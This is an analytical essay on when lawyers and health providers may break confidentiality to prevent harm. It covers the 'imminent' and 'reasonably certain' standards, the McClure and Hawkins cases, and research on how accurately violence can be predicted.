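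In the health privacy rule, as in the environmental statute, "imminent" describes the threat, so a provider could argue that a threat is imminent even if the injury will come later. In practice, providers have found the wording stricter than that. In January 2021 HHS proposed replacing "serious and imminent threat" with "serious and reasonably foreseeable threat". It was concerned that providers were keeping quiet because they could not tell how soon a harm would come.

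Under the proposed definition, a threat would be reasonably foreseeable if an ordinary person, knowing what the provider knew, could conclude that harm was reasonably likely without disclosure. This test depends on how likely the harm is, and it is more demanding than the word "foreseeable" suggests. A provider worried that a patient might attempt suicide could tell a relative without first deciding whether the patient would act that day or that month. HHS has not put the proposal into effect, and the regulation still requires a "serious and imminent" threat.

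The Stored Communications Act lets companies volunteer information to the authorities in an emergency. Congress added this exception in 2001 for cases where a company "reasonably believes" that an emergency involving "immediate danger" of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. In 2002, for the contents of messages, it removed the word "immediate" and required only a good-faith belief. It made the same changes for customer records, such as names and addresses, in 2006.

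The House committee that considered the 2002 change said companies had found the original test too difficult to meet and might have withheld information in real emergencies. HHS heard a similar complaint from health providers. Both groups had to judge timing from incomplete information, and silence was the safest course when they were unsure.

The Act still requires an emergency that calls for disclosure "without delay", but the danger of death no longer has to be immediate. If a message shows that someone has planted a bomb set to go off in ten days, the danger may not be immediate, but the current wording permits disclosure on the first day because the police need to start searching at once. It leaves more doubt about a vague plan for the following year, which may not be an emergency.

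The exception permits disclosure but does not require it. Companies can also set themselves a stricter test than the law does. OpenAI, for example, required imminent risk before referring a user to the police or another authority.

### The case for requiring imminence

A timing trigger limits how far ahead a professional may act on a prediction. In the PBS NewsHour debate, Pasternak raised a similar concern about prediction under the proposed fraud exception. A lawyer would have to decide, before the client acted, whether the conduct would amount to fraud, which can depend on how the victim later reacts. Judges and juries find that question hard even after the event.

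Predictions of violence have the same weakness, and the comments to the 1983 rule acknowledged that a client "may have a change of mind". The further away the crime is, the more time the client has to reconsider. If one in ten people planning a killing gave up the idea each week, about ninety of every hundred who planned to act in a week would still intend to when the day came, but probably none of a hundred who planned to act in a year. The real rate is unknown and surely varies, but any steady rate makes distant plans less dangerous than near ones.

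For human plans, then, a timing trigger screens out some unlikely harms without requiring the lawyer to estimate a probability. It keeps the lawyer from reporting the prisoner who mutters about finding a witness in ten years' time. This defence does not apply to people whom a chemical has already harmed, or to spilled plutonium, which will stay dangerous whatever anybody decides later. Plutonium-239, a common form, takes about 24,000 years to lose half its radioactivity. In these cases the harm may be decades away and still almost certain.

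Requiring imminent harm also limits lawyers' discretion less than it seems to, because one lawyer could take "imminent" to mean within hours and another within weeks. A fixed period, such as 48 hours, would limit discretion more, but it would not cover a bomb set to go off in ten days.

Another defence of requiring imminence is that it leaves time for other remedies. A lawyer who may not yet disclose has a reason to keep talking to the client, bring in a relative or suggest treatment. If one of these works, the lawyer doesn't have to break the confidence. This is a good reason for patience with a client whose planned harm is months away and who is still willing to listen.

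But some of these remedies depend on the power to disclose. In the PBS NewsHour debate, Moore described a lawyer who finds a false statement in a client's securities filing and tells the client to correct it or the lawyer will. Moore expected the client to correct it, making disclosure unnecessary. Under the 1983 rule, the plutonium lawyer could not make that threat, because the executive knew, or could easily find out, that the lawyer had to keep quiet.

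The comments adopted after the 1983 rule offered lawyers a partial substitute, known as noisy withdrawal. A lawyer whose services a client would use to further a crime or fraud had to stop acting for the client, and could announce the withdrawal and disown documents prepared earlier. This could alert others that something was wrong without revealing what. Harrington thought lawyers would hesitate to use it because it contradicted the text of the rule and appeared only in the comments. Noisy withdrawal would do little about the plutonium spill, which was an accident that the executive was not using the lawyer's work to conceal. Nor would people know to avoid the water just because a law firm announced that it had stopped acting for a power company.

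A rule can require a lawyer to try other remedies without also requiring that the harm be imminent. The older California rule reproduced by Zipser and colleagues did not specify how soon the harm had to occur. But before disclosing, a lawyer had to take certain steps "if reasonable under the circumstances", including trying to persuade the client not to commit the crime and telling the client that the lawyer could reveal it. A lawyer with only minutes to act could therefore skip steps that a lawyer with months would have to take. The requirement gave the client a chance to reconsider and still let the lawyer disclose if persuasion failed.

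The remaining defence is the familiar one, which Pasternak also made, that clients who don't trust their lawyers "won't tell us". Candour may matter most when harm is distant, because the lawyer then has the most time to change the client's mind.

Moore replied that 41 jurisdictions already let lawyers disclose a client's intention to commit an economic crime, and that clients there had not stopped consulting lawyers or confiding in them. She gave no figures on clients' behavior, and economic crime differs from violence or poisoning. Moore also cited a survey in which the law professor Fred Zacharias asked clients about hypothetical cases and found that they did not expect absolute confidentiality.

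The survey result weakens the candour argument for "imminent" in particular. If clients already assume that there are exceptions, one word in one exception is unlikely to affect what they say. Pasternak himself expected clients to learn about the new rules from television and word of mouth. They would learn that lawyers sometimes disclose confidences, but probably not whether the harm has to be imminent. A large company with its own legal department is different, because its staff can read the rule. Dorf's chief executive might not have told the lawyer about the plutonium if the lawyer had been free to report it. The lawyer could not then have urged a clean-up, but the urging had no effect anyway.

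The arsenic case is harder for both sides than the plutonium case because the poisoner can still stop, and a trusted lawyer might persuade him to. But he may give another dose on any day the lawyer spends trying. Under a rule like California's older one, the lawyer could make one serious attempt and then call the police if the client refused. A literal reading of the 1983 rule would have the lawyer keep trying until the next dose was likely to kill.

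## What goes wrong when harm must be reasonably certain?

Under the "reasonably certain" standard, lawyers no longer have to wait until a slow poison is about to kill someone before they speak. But a lawyer who takes the phrase literally will stay silent about harms that are likely but far from certain. The phrase also seems to exclude a small chance of a disaster, however many people would die. And a lawyer who isn't sure whether anyone is in danger gets no guidance on how much to find out before speaking.

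### Waiting for near certainty

Suppose a client tells his lawyer that he is going to shoot his business partner. The lawyer knows him well and puts the chance that he will do it at 60 per cent. Few people would call that reasonably certain, and a lawyer who takes the phrase to mean at least 95 per cent would stay silent. If a hundred lawyers with clients like this one stayed silent, about sixty of the clients would shoot their partners.

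Comment [6] lowers the standard to a "present and substantial threat", but that only helps lawyers who can rely on the comment. Hierschbiel (2011), then general counsel of the Oregon State Bar, pointed out in *Disclosing Client Confidences* that the comment is not binding in Oregon, although the state's rule uses the ABA's phrase. The best available answer to Hierschbiel's question, "How certain do you have to be?", was the comment's definition, which Oregon lawyers could cite but not rely on.

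Oregon lawyers have another way to report the planned shooting. A separate exception lets them reveal a client's intention to commit a crime, and it does not specify how sure they must be of that intention. According to Hierschbiel, authorities on similar rules agree that mere suspicion is not enough and that the belief needs some basis in fact. The Massachusetts ethics committee, whose rule also stated no standard, settled on "reasonably likely". It wanted a standard low enough to prevent serious harm but high enough to exclude the mere possibility of a crime. The lawyer who puts the chance at 60 per cent could probably report the plan under that standard.

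Reading "reasonably certain" literally does the most damage when the harm depends on what somebody decides to do. Laboratory tests can show with near certainty that a town's water is dangerous, but no test can show whether a client will shoot someone. A lawyer who waits for the same certainty about what people will do will almost never break a confidence.

A permissive rule makes this worse, because a lawyer who stays silent never breaks it, while one who discloses on too little evidence may face discipline or a claim from the client. A lawyer unsure what "reasonably certain" means therefore has a personal reason to read it strictly.

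### A small chance of a disaster

Suppose a lawyer's client owns a dam above a town of 3,000 people. An engineer's confidential report gives the dam a 2 per cent chance of failing in the coming winter, and the owner refuses to lower the water. If the dam fails at night, most of the town will drown. The lawyer has good evidence of the danger, but the deaths are very unlikely.

The dam will either fail or hold for everybody at once, so the chance that somebody drowns is about 2 per cent whether 30 people live below it or 3,000. Counting victims across the town therefore doesn't make the harm almost certain, as it did with the poisoned water.

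The rule treats severity as a threshold. Once a harm amounts to death or substantial bodily harm, the rule requires the same likelihood however many people would die. The comment leaves a little room for a broader reading, because people sometimes call a threat substantial because of how severe the harm would be rather than how likely it is. A lawyer who read the word that way could warn the town. The Restatement's illustration of the defective component, where a slight chance of injury is not enough, points towards the narrower reading, though it does not involve thousands of deaths.

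Excluding small chances of harm has the advantage of keeping ordinary safety files confidential. Airlines, drug makers and chemical plants run some risk of killing many people, and their lawyers routinely handle documents about those risks. If a 2 per cent chance of disaster is enough to justify disclosure, a lawyer will ask whether one in a thousand is, and then one in a million. A rule with no lower limit would let an airline's lawyer publish almost any safety file. Regulators also already know about many of these risks, and they employ engineers who can judge them better than a lawyer can.

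This defence is weaker for the dam, because the owner has kept the report from the people who could judge it. A rule could cover such cases by accepting a lower likelihood for greater harms, while still setting a minimum. Hierschbiel advises lawyers to consider the seriousness and imminence of the injury, the alternatives to disclosure and the damage to the client. But these factors, like most of the Restatement's, matter only once the harm is reasonably certain.

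### The missing children in *McClure v. Thompson*

The lawyers in the examples of the dangerous client and the dam at least have an estimate to work from. Christopher Mecca, a defence lawyer in Oregon, had to decide whether two children were alive when the only person who knew would not tell him. His decision led to *McClure v. Thompson*, the main American case on how much a lawyer must find out before disclosing a confidence. Fletcher (2003) set out the facts for the majority of a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

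On Tuesday 24 April 1984, Carol Jones was found dead at home in Grants Pass, with many blows to her head, arms and hands. Two of her children, Michael, 14, and Tanya, 10, were missing, and so was a revolver. Investigators found the fingerprints of a family friend, Robert McClure, in the blood. Police arrested him that Saturday, and his mother hired Mecca the same day.

McClure first claimed that someone was framing him, but he also asked Mecca to help remove possible evidence, and Mecca refused. On Sunday night McClure's sister called Mecca in a panic. She was convinced that her brother had killed Jones, but she had reason to think the children were alive, perhaps tied up somewhere. Mecca arranged a meeting at the jail, where the sister begged McClure to say where the children were, but he denied everything.

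On Monday McClure began describing sexual fantasies about young girls and things he had done on drugs. Mecca became sure that McClure had killed Jones. That night, after visiting the crime scene, Mecca went back to the jail and remarked that everyone remembers certain back roads and remote places. McClure described two locations and, as Mecca tried to leave, offered to draw a map. Mecca wrote in his notes that he felt at that point the children were dead, but wasn't sure.

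Very late that night McClure telephoned to say he knew who did it. When Mecca asked him about this on Tuesday morning, McClure said Satan had killed Carol. Mecca asked about the children, and McClure replied, "Jesus saved the kids." Mecca took this to mean they were alive, although he also suspected the remark had a sexual meaning.

Mecca again asked other lawyers for advice. At noon he met the prosecutor and the undersheriff, hinted that he had useful information and tried to negotiate a plea. The prosecutor refused. A law enforcement official said that the state bar association and the attorney general both thought it unwise for Mecca to hand over the information, and that Mecca replied that he still wanted to, even if he faced sanctions.

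Mecca went back to the jail and told McClure that if there was any possibility the children were alive, the two of them were obliged to disclose where the children were. McClure did not say that they were dead. Mecca then had his secretary call the sheriff's department anonymously with directions. Deputies found the children that day and the next, more than 60 miles apart. Each had died from a single gunshot wound to the head.

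Mecca withdrew from the case. Prosecutors used extensive evidence from the discovery of the bodies and told the jury about the anonymous call. The jury convicted McClure of all three murders, and he received three consecutive life sentences.

Mecca had never asked McClure whether he had killed the children or whether they were alive. Mecca later explained that he generally took a low-key approach to questioning clients. He also did not warn McClure that the map would lead the police to evidence against him if the children were dead. In court, Mecca said he had thought it possible that the children were alive, but would not have called it a strong possibility.

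### Why the majority accepted Mecca's belief

McClure challenged his convictions, arguing that Mecca's disclosure had denied him the effective lawyer guaranteed by the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution. The judges used the 1983 version of the ABA rule as a guide to what a competent lawyer would have done, so they had to consider a crime "likely to result in imminent death" rather than a reasonably certain death. But both the 1983 and 2002 versions require that the lawyer "reasonably believes" disclosure necessary, and neither specifies how much the lawyer must check.

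The majority accepted, with some doubt, the lower courts' finding that McClure had consented. Mecca had inferred consent from the map and from signs such as nodding. But consent counts only if the client understands the consequences, and Mecca had not explained them, so the disclosure had to qualify under the exception for preventing a crime. Massachusetts' highest court later cited *McClure* on informed consent in *Commonwealth v. Tate* (2022).

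McClure had already finished whatever he was going to do to the children, so it was unclear whether any crime remained to prevent. The majority answered that if he had left them alive in the woods, their deaths would turn a kidnapping into murder. On that reasoning, the exception could cover a crime that would become more serious if nobody acted. Under the 2002 text a lawyer could skip this argument, because the harm no longer has to come from a crime.

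McClure argued that a lawyer needs a "firm factual basis" before breaking a confidence, a phrase he took from cases in which lawyers suspected their clients would lie in court. The majority rejected this standard because the confidentiality rule requires only a reasonable belief. *Strickland v. Washington* (1984), the Supreme Court decision on ineffective lawyers, also uses a reasonableness standard. The majority adopted "objective reasonableness in light of the surrounding circumstances".

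This standard does not let a lawyer skip checking altogether. Under *Strickland*, a defence lawyer must investigate reasonably or have a reasonable ground for not doing so, and the majority accepted that a belief may be unreasonable if the lawyer did too little to test it. But under *Strickland* judges must also defer heavily to the lawyer's judgment, and the client's behaviour can affect how much investigation is reasonable.

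The trial judge in the federal case had found that McClure controlled the flow of information and deliberately let Mecca believe that the children were alive. There was no evidence at the time that anyone had hurt them, apart from their disappearance and the days that had passed. The trial judge also found that Mecca had investigated as well as he could in very difficult circumstances. The majority had to accept findings like these unless they were clearly wrong, and it held that Mecca's belief was reasonable. It called the case "close" and admitted that it might have decided differently if it had not had to defer to the trial judge. The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal.

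The majority did not explain how a possibility that Mecca would not call strong could make a death "likely". One explanation is that two things were uncertain: whether the children were alive, and whether they would die without help if they were. Two children tied up in remote woods would probably die unless someone found them, even in the mild weather that Mecca remembered. But the chance that they were still alive after a week was small, so the chance that they were alive and would die without help was also small. The 2002 text has the same problem, and a lawyer who read "reasonably certain" literally would have had to stay silent.

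### Why the dissent wanted a direct question

Ferguson (2003), dissenting in *Robert A. McClure v. Frank Thompson*, thought the majority's standard gave lawyers no guidance. He proposed examining how much information the lawyer had, how much the lawyer did to resolve any doubts, and how convinced the lawyer was. He found Mecca's conduct inadequate on all three.

Most of the criticism is that Mecca never asked McClure whether he had killed the children. Ferguson argued that asking could not have hurt McClure's defence, because lawyer-client privilege would have protected the answer. Mecca instead relied on McClure's silence after telling him that they had to disclose if there was any chance the children were alive. Ferguson thought that McClure's silence after that warning suggested the children were dead.

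The timing supports this argument. Early on Monday, a blunt question might have made McClure stop talking before he revealed any location. By Tuesday Mecca had the map, so he could ask without losing the information needed for a rescue. If McClure had said the children were dead, Mecca would have had no ground for disclosure unless he had reason to disbelieve him. If McClure had said they were alive, the case for disclosure would have been much stronger, and if he had refused to answer, Mecca would have been about where he was before. McClure had spent two days talking in riddles and might have lied, but even a doubtful answer was worth seeking because the question would have taken only a few seconds.

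Ferguson also thought Mecca should have driven to the places on the map, an option Mecca and McClure had discussed. This argument is less convincing, because if the children were alive, they needed help quickly, and the sheriff could send several deputies to both places at once. Even the deputies did not find both children until the following day. One lawyer with a rough map would probably have taken longer, and might have come across a crime scene alone.

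Ferguson treated a reference in Mecca's notes to finding "bodies" as a sign that Mecca did not really think the children were alive, but Mecca wrote those notes after the deputies had found the children. The attempt to bargain with the prosecutor is harder to explain. A lawyer who thought two children were dying would not normally spend part of the day on a plea deal, and a lawyer with time for that meeting certainly had time to ask a question.

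Ferguson based his argument for a "firm factual basis" on the perjury cases. If lawyers need firm grounds before reporting that a client will lie in court, they should need at least as much before implicating a client in a murder, where a mistake does the client far more harm. But a mistaken silence is also far worse in a case like this, as he acknowledged, because a court can hear other evidence against a lying witness, while nobody can revive a child who has died in the woods. Since a mistake in either direction does more harm than in a perjury case, the comparison doesn't show that lawyers should need equally firm grounds, but it does give them a good reason to ask a question whose answer could prevent both mistakes.

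The majority's standard also judges a lawyer's belief partly by what the lawyer knew, so a lawyer who wants to disclose can protect that belief by not asking questions. Mecca may not have reasoned this way, but he testified that he "allowed" himself to believe that the children might somehow be alive, and a direct answer could have ended that hope. A duty to ask an obvious question when there is time would remove the advantage of not knowing. It would be much less demanding than a duty to have firm evidence, which a client can keep the lawyer from getting by refusing to answer.

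Hierschbiel drew a similar lesson for Oregon lawyers, advising them to investigate or inquire further and to check their belief with colleagues as far as the rules allow. Hierschbiel also suggests revealing a little at first, and adding more only if the listener does not grasp the danger. This limits the damage if the lawyer is wrong, but it would not have helped McClure, because the least that Mecca could usefully disclose was the two locations, which led the police to the bodies.

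### A stricter standard in *Hawkins v. King County*

Mecca broke a confidence on little evidence. Richard Sanders, a defence lawyer in Washington state, had more evidence but stayed silent, and an appeals court sided with him too. The judgment in *Hawkins v. King County* (Swanson, 1979) predates both versions of the ABA rule discussed here.

On 1 July 1975, police booked Michael Hawkins for possessing marijuana, and two days later the court appointed Sanders to defend him. Hawkins wanted to get out of jail. His mother's lawyer told Sanders, and repeated in a letter, that Hawkins was mentally ill and dangerous. A psychiatrist then telephoned and wrote to say that Hawkins was a danger to himself and others and should stay in custody. At the bail hearing on 9 July, Sanders did not volunteer any of this. Neither the judge nor the prosecutor asked, and the judge released Hawkins.

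Eight days later Hawkins attacked his mother, then jumped off a bridge and lost both legs as a result. He and his mother sued Sanders, arguing that the rules for bail hearings and lawyers' ethics had required Sanders to tell the judge, and that he'd had a common-law duty (one developed by judges) to warn people in danger.

The court found no clear law requiring a defence lawyer to volunteer information that would keep a client in jail. It adopted a standard for the duty to warn from an outside party's brief. If a warning would harm the client, any duty to give one is "permissive at most, unless it appears beyond a reasonable doubt" that the client has a "firm intention" to seriously injure someone who is unaware of the danger.

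*Hawkins* sets a very strict standard for when a lawyer *must* warn, but it doesn't forbid disclosure without proof beyond reasonable doubt. The phrase "permissive at most" leaves room for a lawyer with weaker evidence to choose to warn. The standard of proof also applies to the client's intention, not to whether an injury will follow. A client determined to poison someone with a harmless powder would meet this part of the test, but a confused and violent client with no plan would not.

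The court used different wordings. Earlier in the same discussion, Swanson described support for a duty to warn once a lawyer learns that a client "plans an assault or other violent crime", and near the end limited the duty to cases where information "convinces counsel" of the client's intention. A lawyer can be convinced of something and still have a reasonable doubt about it, so these wordings could give different results.

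None of the versions would have helped the Hawkins family. The mother and sister already knew that Hawkins might be dangerous and that he was out of jail. Sanders had no information about a planned attack, and the information he did have came from other people, not his client. The court used these facts to distinguish *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which a patient told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a woman who knew nothing of the danger. California's highest court held that her parents could sue over the failure to protect her.

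The source of the information is a poor reason to discount it, since a psychiatrist's written warning may be better evidence of danger than an angry remark by the client. The lack of a plan matters more, because nobody can tell from a general description of someone as dangerous whom he will hurt, or whether he will hurt anybody. But the court did not expect Sanders to find out. He had spoken to Hawkins for about 45 minutes before the psychiatrist's warnings arrived, and the court did not discuss whether he should have gone back to ask about violence.

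*Hawkins* therefore gives lawyers who prefer silence the same advantage that *McClure* gives lawyers who want to disclose. If a duty arises only once a lawyer is convinced of a client's intention, the lawyer can avoid it by asking no questions. Requiring more certainty does not solve this problem and may make it worse, because the lawyer must know more before having to act.

### How far the wording guides lawyers

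A strict phrase can cause missed harms only if lawyers pay attention to it, and researchers have rarely examined directly whether they do. One exception is *Testing the Radical Experiment*, a 1994 study by the law professor Leslie Levin of how lawyers respond to clients who intend to harm others. Zacharias's survey of lawyers and clients in Tompkins County, New York, examined what lawyers told clients about confidentiality and whether the exceptions led clients to hold things back, according to *Fred Zacharias's Skeptical Moralism*. To isolate the effect of a phrase such as "reasonably certain", a researcher would have to compare lawyers who faced similar clients under different wordings.

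Mecca's conduct suggests that the rule's wording had little influence on him. Oregon's rule at the time let a lawyer reveal a client's intention to commit a crime, without requiring the crime to be imminent or likely, but he did not act as though he felt safe under it. He thought he might be sanctioned, heard that disclosure was unwise, and wrote afterwards that he "had to do the correct thing".

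Lawyers in an older Minnesota case had much firmer evidence and stayed silent. David Spaulding was suing over a 1956 car crash when a doctor working for the defence examined him and found a life-threatening aneurysm, a weak bulge in an artery. The defence lawyers settled the case without telling him. Cramton and Knowles (1998), in *Professional Secrecy*, concluded that the lawyers had decided to stay silent largely on their own, without consulting their clients. The case closely resembles the Restatement's example of the plaintiff with an undiagnosed condition.

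No confidentiality rule prevented the lawyers from asking their clients for permission to tell Spaulding. Two families on the defence side had each lost a young relative in the same crash, and Cramton and Knowles think it unlikely that these families would have let another family suffer the same loss to save money. They blame the apparent failure to ask on habits of practice in the 1950s, when lawyers often made decisions for their clients, treated the insurance company as the real client, and assumed that insurers cared only about money. A broader exception to confidentiality might not have changed what these lawyers did, because they do not seem to have asked for permission at all.

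Cramton and Knowles also cite research by Marvin Mindes, who found that lawyers thought clients wanted a trickster bent on winning, when clients actually wanted a caring adviser. A lawyer who assumes this may never discover that a client would agree to a warning. If the client consented, the lawyer could give the warning without deciding whether the harm was reasonably certain.

Wording may still matter despite these cases. Mecca and the Spaulding lawyers are a tiny and unusual sample, and courts and scholars noticed them because something had gone wrong. Cramton and Knowles hoped that most lawyers who knew of a danger as serious and likely as Spaulding's would break a rule that required silence, but they did not think the profession should depend on lawyers willing to risk their careers. A wider exception would matter most to a lawyer who wants to warn someone but will not break the rules.

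## How well can trained people judge how likely violence is, and how soon?

A probability trigger is useful only if professionals can judge how likely a harm is, and a timing trigger only if they can judge how soon it will come. Most of the evidence comes from psychiatrists, psychologists and nurses assessing patients or prisoners, not from lawyers. These assessors can usually rank people by how dangerous they are. They are much less reliable at estimating the probability of violence, and little is known about how well anyone outside a hospital can judge when an attack will come.

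### How likely

Early predictions of violence were poor. After a 1966 US Supreme Court decision, 966 patients left maximum-security hospitals or moved to lower security. Researchers found that only 20 per cent were convicted again, according to *Risky Business* (2011), an article on the pressures facing people who assess violence risk. In 1981 the psychologist John Monahan reviewed the existing research and found that predictions of dangerousness were wrong in two cases out of three, as the psychiatrist Norko later recounted.

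Since then many clinicians have adopted structured risk tools, which list factors such as past violence and drug use. Some tools combine the factors by formula, while others leave the clinician to weigh them and rate the risk as low, moderate or high. Fazel, Singh and colleagues (2012), in *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour*, pooled studies of nine common tools, covering 24,847 people in 13 countries.

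For the tools designed to predict violence, they reported a sensitivity of 92 per cent and a specificity of 36 per cent. This means that assessors had rated 92 per cent of the people who became violent as moderate or high risk, and 36 per cent of those who did not as low risk. The tools therefore missed few of the people who became violent, but wrongly classed nearly two-thirds of the others as moderate or high risk.

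A professional deciding whether to disclose needs a different figure, the share of people rated as a risk who go on to be violent. Researchers call this the positive predictive value, and its median across the samples was 41 per cent. It depends on how common violence is in the group as well as on the tool. In the typical sample 32 per cent of people became violent, so among 1,000 such people the results would look roughly like this:

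| | Became violent | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Rated moderate or high risk | 294 | 435 |
| Rated low risk | 26 | 245 |

If someone disclosed every moderate or high rating, about six in ten disclosures would be false alarms. Such a rating doesn't show that violence is more likely than not, let alone reasonably certain. Disclosing only the high ratings would reduce the false alarms but miss more of the people who became violent.

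Low ratings were more dependable. About 91 per cent of people rated low risk did not become violent, compared with 68 per cent of everyone in the typical sample. Fazel and colleagues suggested using the tools to screen out people at low risk and concluded that the evidence did not support basing detention or release on a tool alone.

The 41 per cent also covers a long period: across all the samples, researchers followed people for an average of about four years. A patient with a 41 per cent chance of violence over four years may be very unlikely to hurt anybody this week, so the figure is little help to a professional whose rule requires imminent harm.

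### Ranking people and estimating their risk

Newer research has not produced much better predictions. Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues (2023), in *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations*, reviewed 50 studies of patients leaving secure psychiatric hospitals. Most reported only one measure of accuracy, the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person who became violent had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For later violent offences, the four tools with enough good studies to combine had AUCs between 0.64 and 0.72.

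An assessor's probabilities can be wrong even when the AUC is good. Suppose an assessor gives a 90 per cent chance of violence to everybody who later becomes violent, and an 80 per cent chance to everybody else. The ranking is perfect, so the AUC is 1, but the assessor has judged a large number of harmless people likely to be violent.

Calibration is the match between predicted and actual rates. If an assessor is well calibrated, about 30 in every 100 people given a 30 per cent chance of violence turn out to be violent. A probability trigger depends on calibration because the professional has to know whether the risk is above some level. Only one of the 50 studies measured calibration. Ogonah and colleagues rated 49 of the studies at high risk of bias, largely because of weaknesses like this in their analysis, although they thought their checklist might be too strict for research on crime.

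Nearly all of the studies also counted new offences in official records instead of violence itself, so an unreported assault would make a correct warning look like a false alarm.

### How soon

The forensic psychiatrist Robert Simon argued that psychiatry cannot identify "imminent" violence. If he is right, a rule that depends on how soon violence will happen requires a judgment that even specialists cannot make.

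Some of Simon's colleagues thought violence in the near future was easier to predict. Mossman, another forensic psychiatrist, described a 1998 speech in which Renée Binder, then president of the American Academy of Psychiatry and the Law, summarised her own research as showing that short-term predictions were more accurate than long-term ones. The American Psychiatric Association's *Resource Document on Psychiatric Violence Risk Assessment* (2012) found no such advantage for periods longer than three months. Ogonah and colleagues found no difference in AUC between predictions for the first year and predictions for later years. But an attack eleven months away is not imminent, so these comparisons do not test Simon's argument.

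The best evidence on predicting violence hours or days ahead comes from psychiatric wards, where nurses use short checklists to judge the risk of aggression over the next 24 hours. *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence in forensic psychiatric hospitals* (Ramesh, Igoumenou and colleagues, 2018) compared two of these checklists, the Brøset Violence Checklist and the Dynamic Appraisal of Situational Aggression (DASA), with seven tools meant for longer periods.

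| | 24-hour checklists | Longer-term tools |
|---|---|---|
| AUC (median) | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Sensitivity | 59% | 75% |
| Specificity | 99% | 56% |
| Rated a risk and became violent (median) | 36% | 55% |
| Rated low risk and did not (median) | 99% | 75% |

The checklists ranked patients' risk more accurately and wrongly flagged fewer of the patients who stayed calm. But a patient whom nurses rated as a risk was still more likely than not to remain nonviolent through the next day. The 36 per cent is also very uncertain, because it comes from only six samples, and the middle half of their results ranged from 10 to 93 per cent. Some studies counted verbal aggression as well as physical violence, so the checklists may be worse at predicting injuries than these results suggest.

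A later and much larger study, *Violence risk prediction in mental health inpatient settings* (Moscovici, Farrokhi and colleagues, 2024), analysed 88,124 daily DASA scores for 3,819 patients at a Toronto hospital. Each day nurses noted which of seven warning signs a patient had shown in the past 24 hours, giving a score from 0 to 7. The researchers then checked whether the patient's first violent incident, verbal or physical, came within the following day.

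An incident followed 3.6 per cent of high-risk scores (4 or more) and 0.3 per cent of scores of 0 or 1, so an incident was roughly twelve times as likely after a high score. Even the very highest scores were followed by an incident only about 5 per cent of the time. Because low scores were so common, about a third of the first incidents came within a day of a score of 0 or 1.

These figures understate what the nurses could detect, because the staff acted on what they saw and probably prevented attacks on some of the days that followed a high score. Of the patients with high scores, 59 per cent received extra medication for agitation or aggression, and nurses may have calmed others by talking to them. The researchers allowed for the medication in their main analysis but had no record of the other steps.

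A smaller study, *The predictive validity of the V-RISK-10 and BVC among involuntarily admitted patients*, reported better results. For physical violence in the first 24 hours after admission, the Brøset checklist had a sensitivity of 84 per cent and a specificity of 99 per cent. For the whole hospital stay, both figures were 80 per cent. However, the researchers chose the cut-off score that worked best for each outcome, and a cut-off chosen that way usually works less well with new patients.

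Clinicians in emergency departments often have to judge the risk of violence without seeing the patient's criminal record or hearing from the family. The American Psychiatric Association reported that their predictions still seemed about as accurate as those from structured tools. But Moscovici and colleagues cite research, including a study of 1,548 emergency patients over a single 24-hour period, in which the DASA, a structured tool, did better than unaided clinical judgment.

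The ward studies weaken Simon's argument if "imminent" means that the danger is unusually high today, because nurses can identify such days with a seven-item list. But the studies support him if the word means that an attack is about to happen. In Toronto, at least 95% of even the highest scores were not followed by an attack.

Judging how likely violence is, and how soon, is harder for a therapist or lawyer, who may see a client for only an hour, than for a ward nurse, who watches the patient all day and can see irritation building. The American Psychiatric Association found no data from community settings on how accurately anyone predicts violence over the coming days or weeks. Serious violence is so rare over such short periods that a study would need a huge number of people. Nobody had therefore shown whether professionals outside hospitals could make the judgment a timing trigger requires.

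### How the answer sheet changes the probability

Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies how people perceive risk, and John Monahan tested whether the probabilities people give for violence can be taken literally. In the first of two experiments in *Probability, Danger, and Coercion* (1994), they showed 191 people, mostly university students, 32 short descriptions of invented psychiatric patients. The descriptions varied in eight respects, including past assaults, anger, delusions and support from friends.

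The students estimated the probability that each patient would harm someone in the next three years. They also decided whether each patient was dangerous, and whether to force the patient into hospital if he or she refused to go.

Everyone read the same descriptions, but there were two versions of the answer sheet. One offered probabilities from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten. The other began with several small probabilities, the lowest being less than one in 1,000, then rose in steps to 40 per cent and ended with "greater than 40%". The average estimate was 44 per cent on the first sheet and 12 per cent on the second.

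Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. In the second experiment, 137 forensic clinicians, with an average of 12 years in practice, judged eight of the same patients. The clinicians' estimates averaged 41 per cent on the first sheet and 19 per cent on the second.

| Clinicians' judgments | Steps of ten | Many small options |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of harm | 41% | 19% |
| Average for the fourth patient | 52% | 27% |
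| Patients judged dangerous | 33% | 33% |
| Patients judged to need compulsory treatment | 35% | 35% |

The order of the patients hardly changed, and the correlation between the two sets of averages was 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match. Slovic and Monahan concluded that people had treated the options as positions on a scale, with little regard for what the numbers meant. A clinician who thought a patient was fairly dangerous chose an answer somewhat past the middle, whatever percentage it showed.

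This is a serious problem for any rule that depends on a stated probability. Suppose a hospital lets its clinicians warn the police when the chance of serious violence is above 50 per cent. Going by the averages, they could warn about the fourth patient if the hospital's form used steps of ten, but not if it offered many small probabilities. On the sheet with steps of ten, 45 per cent of all the clinicians' answers were 50 per cent or higher, while on the sheet with many small probabilities, only 9 per cent were above 40 per cent.

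A rule without a number avoids this problem. The clinicians called a third of the patients dangerous whichever sheet they used, so their use of the word varied less than their percentages. But people disagreed about what "dangerous" meant. Among the students who used steps of ten and applied the word consistently, some began using it at 30 per cent and others only at 90. People probably disagree in similar ways about what "likely" or "reasonably certain" means in a rule.

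Slovic and Monahan wanted experts to tell courts how probable violence is, rather than go back to simply calling somebody dangerous, because a sensible decision depends on the probability. They suggested relying more on statistical studies, and asking how many of 100 similar patients would be violent rather than asking about one person. Another idea was to mark the scale with descriptions of patients whose positions experts had agreed on. A clinician would then only have to decide which of them a new patient most resembled, which uses the ability to rank. The Restatement's illustrations can help lawyers similarly, since it is easier to see that a case resembles the one with the burning building than to say whether the probability of harm is 60 or 80 per cent.

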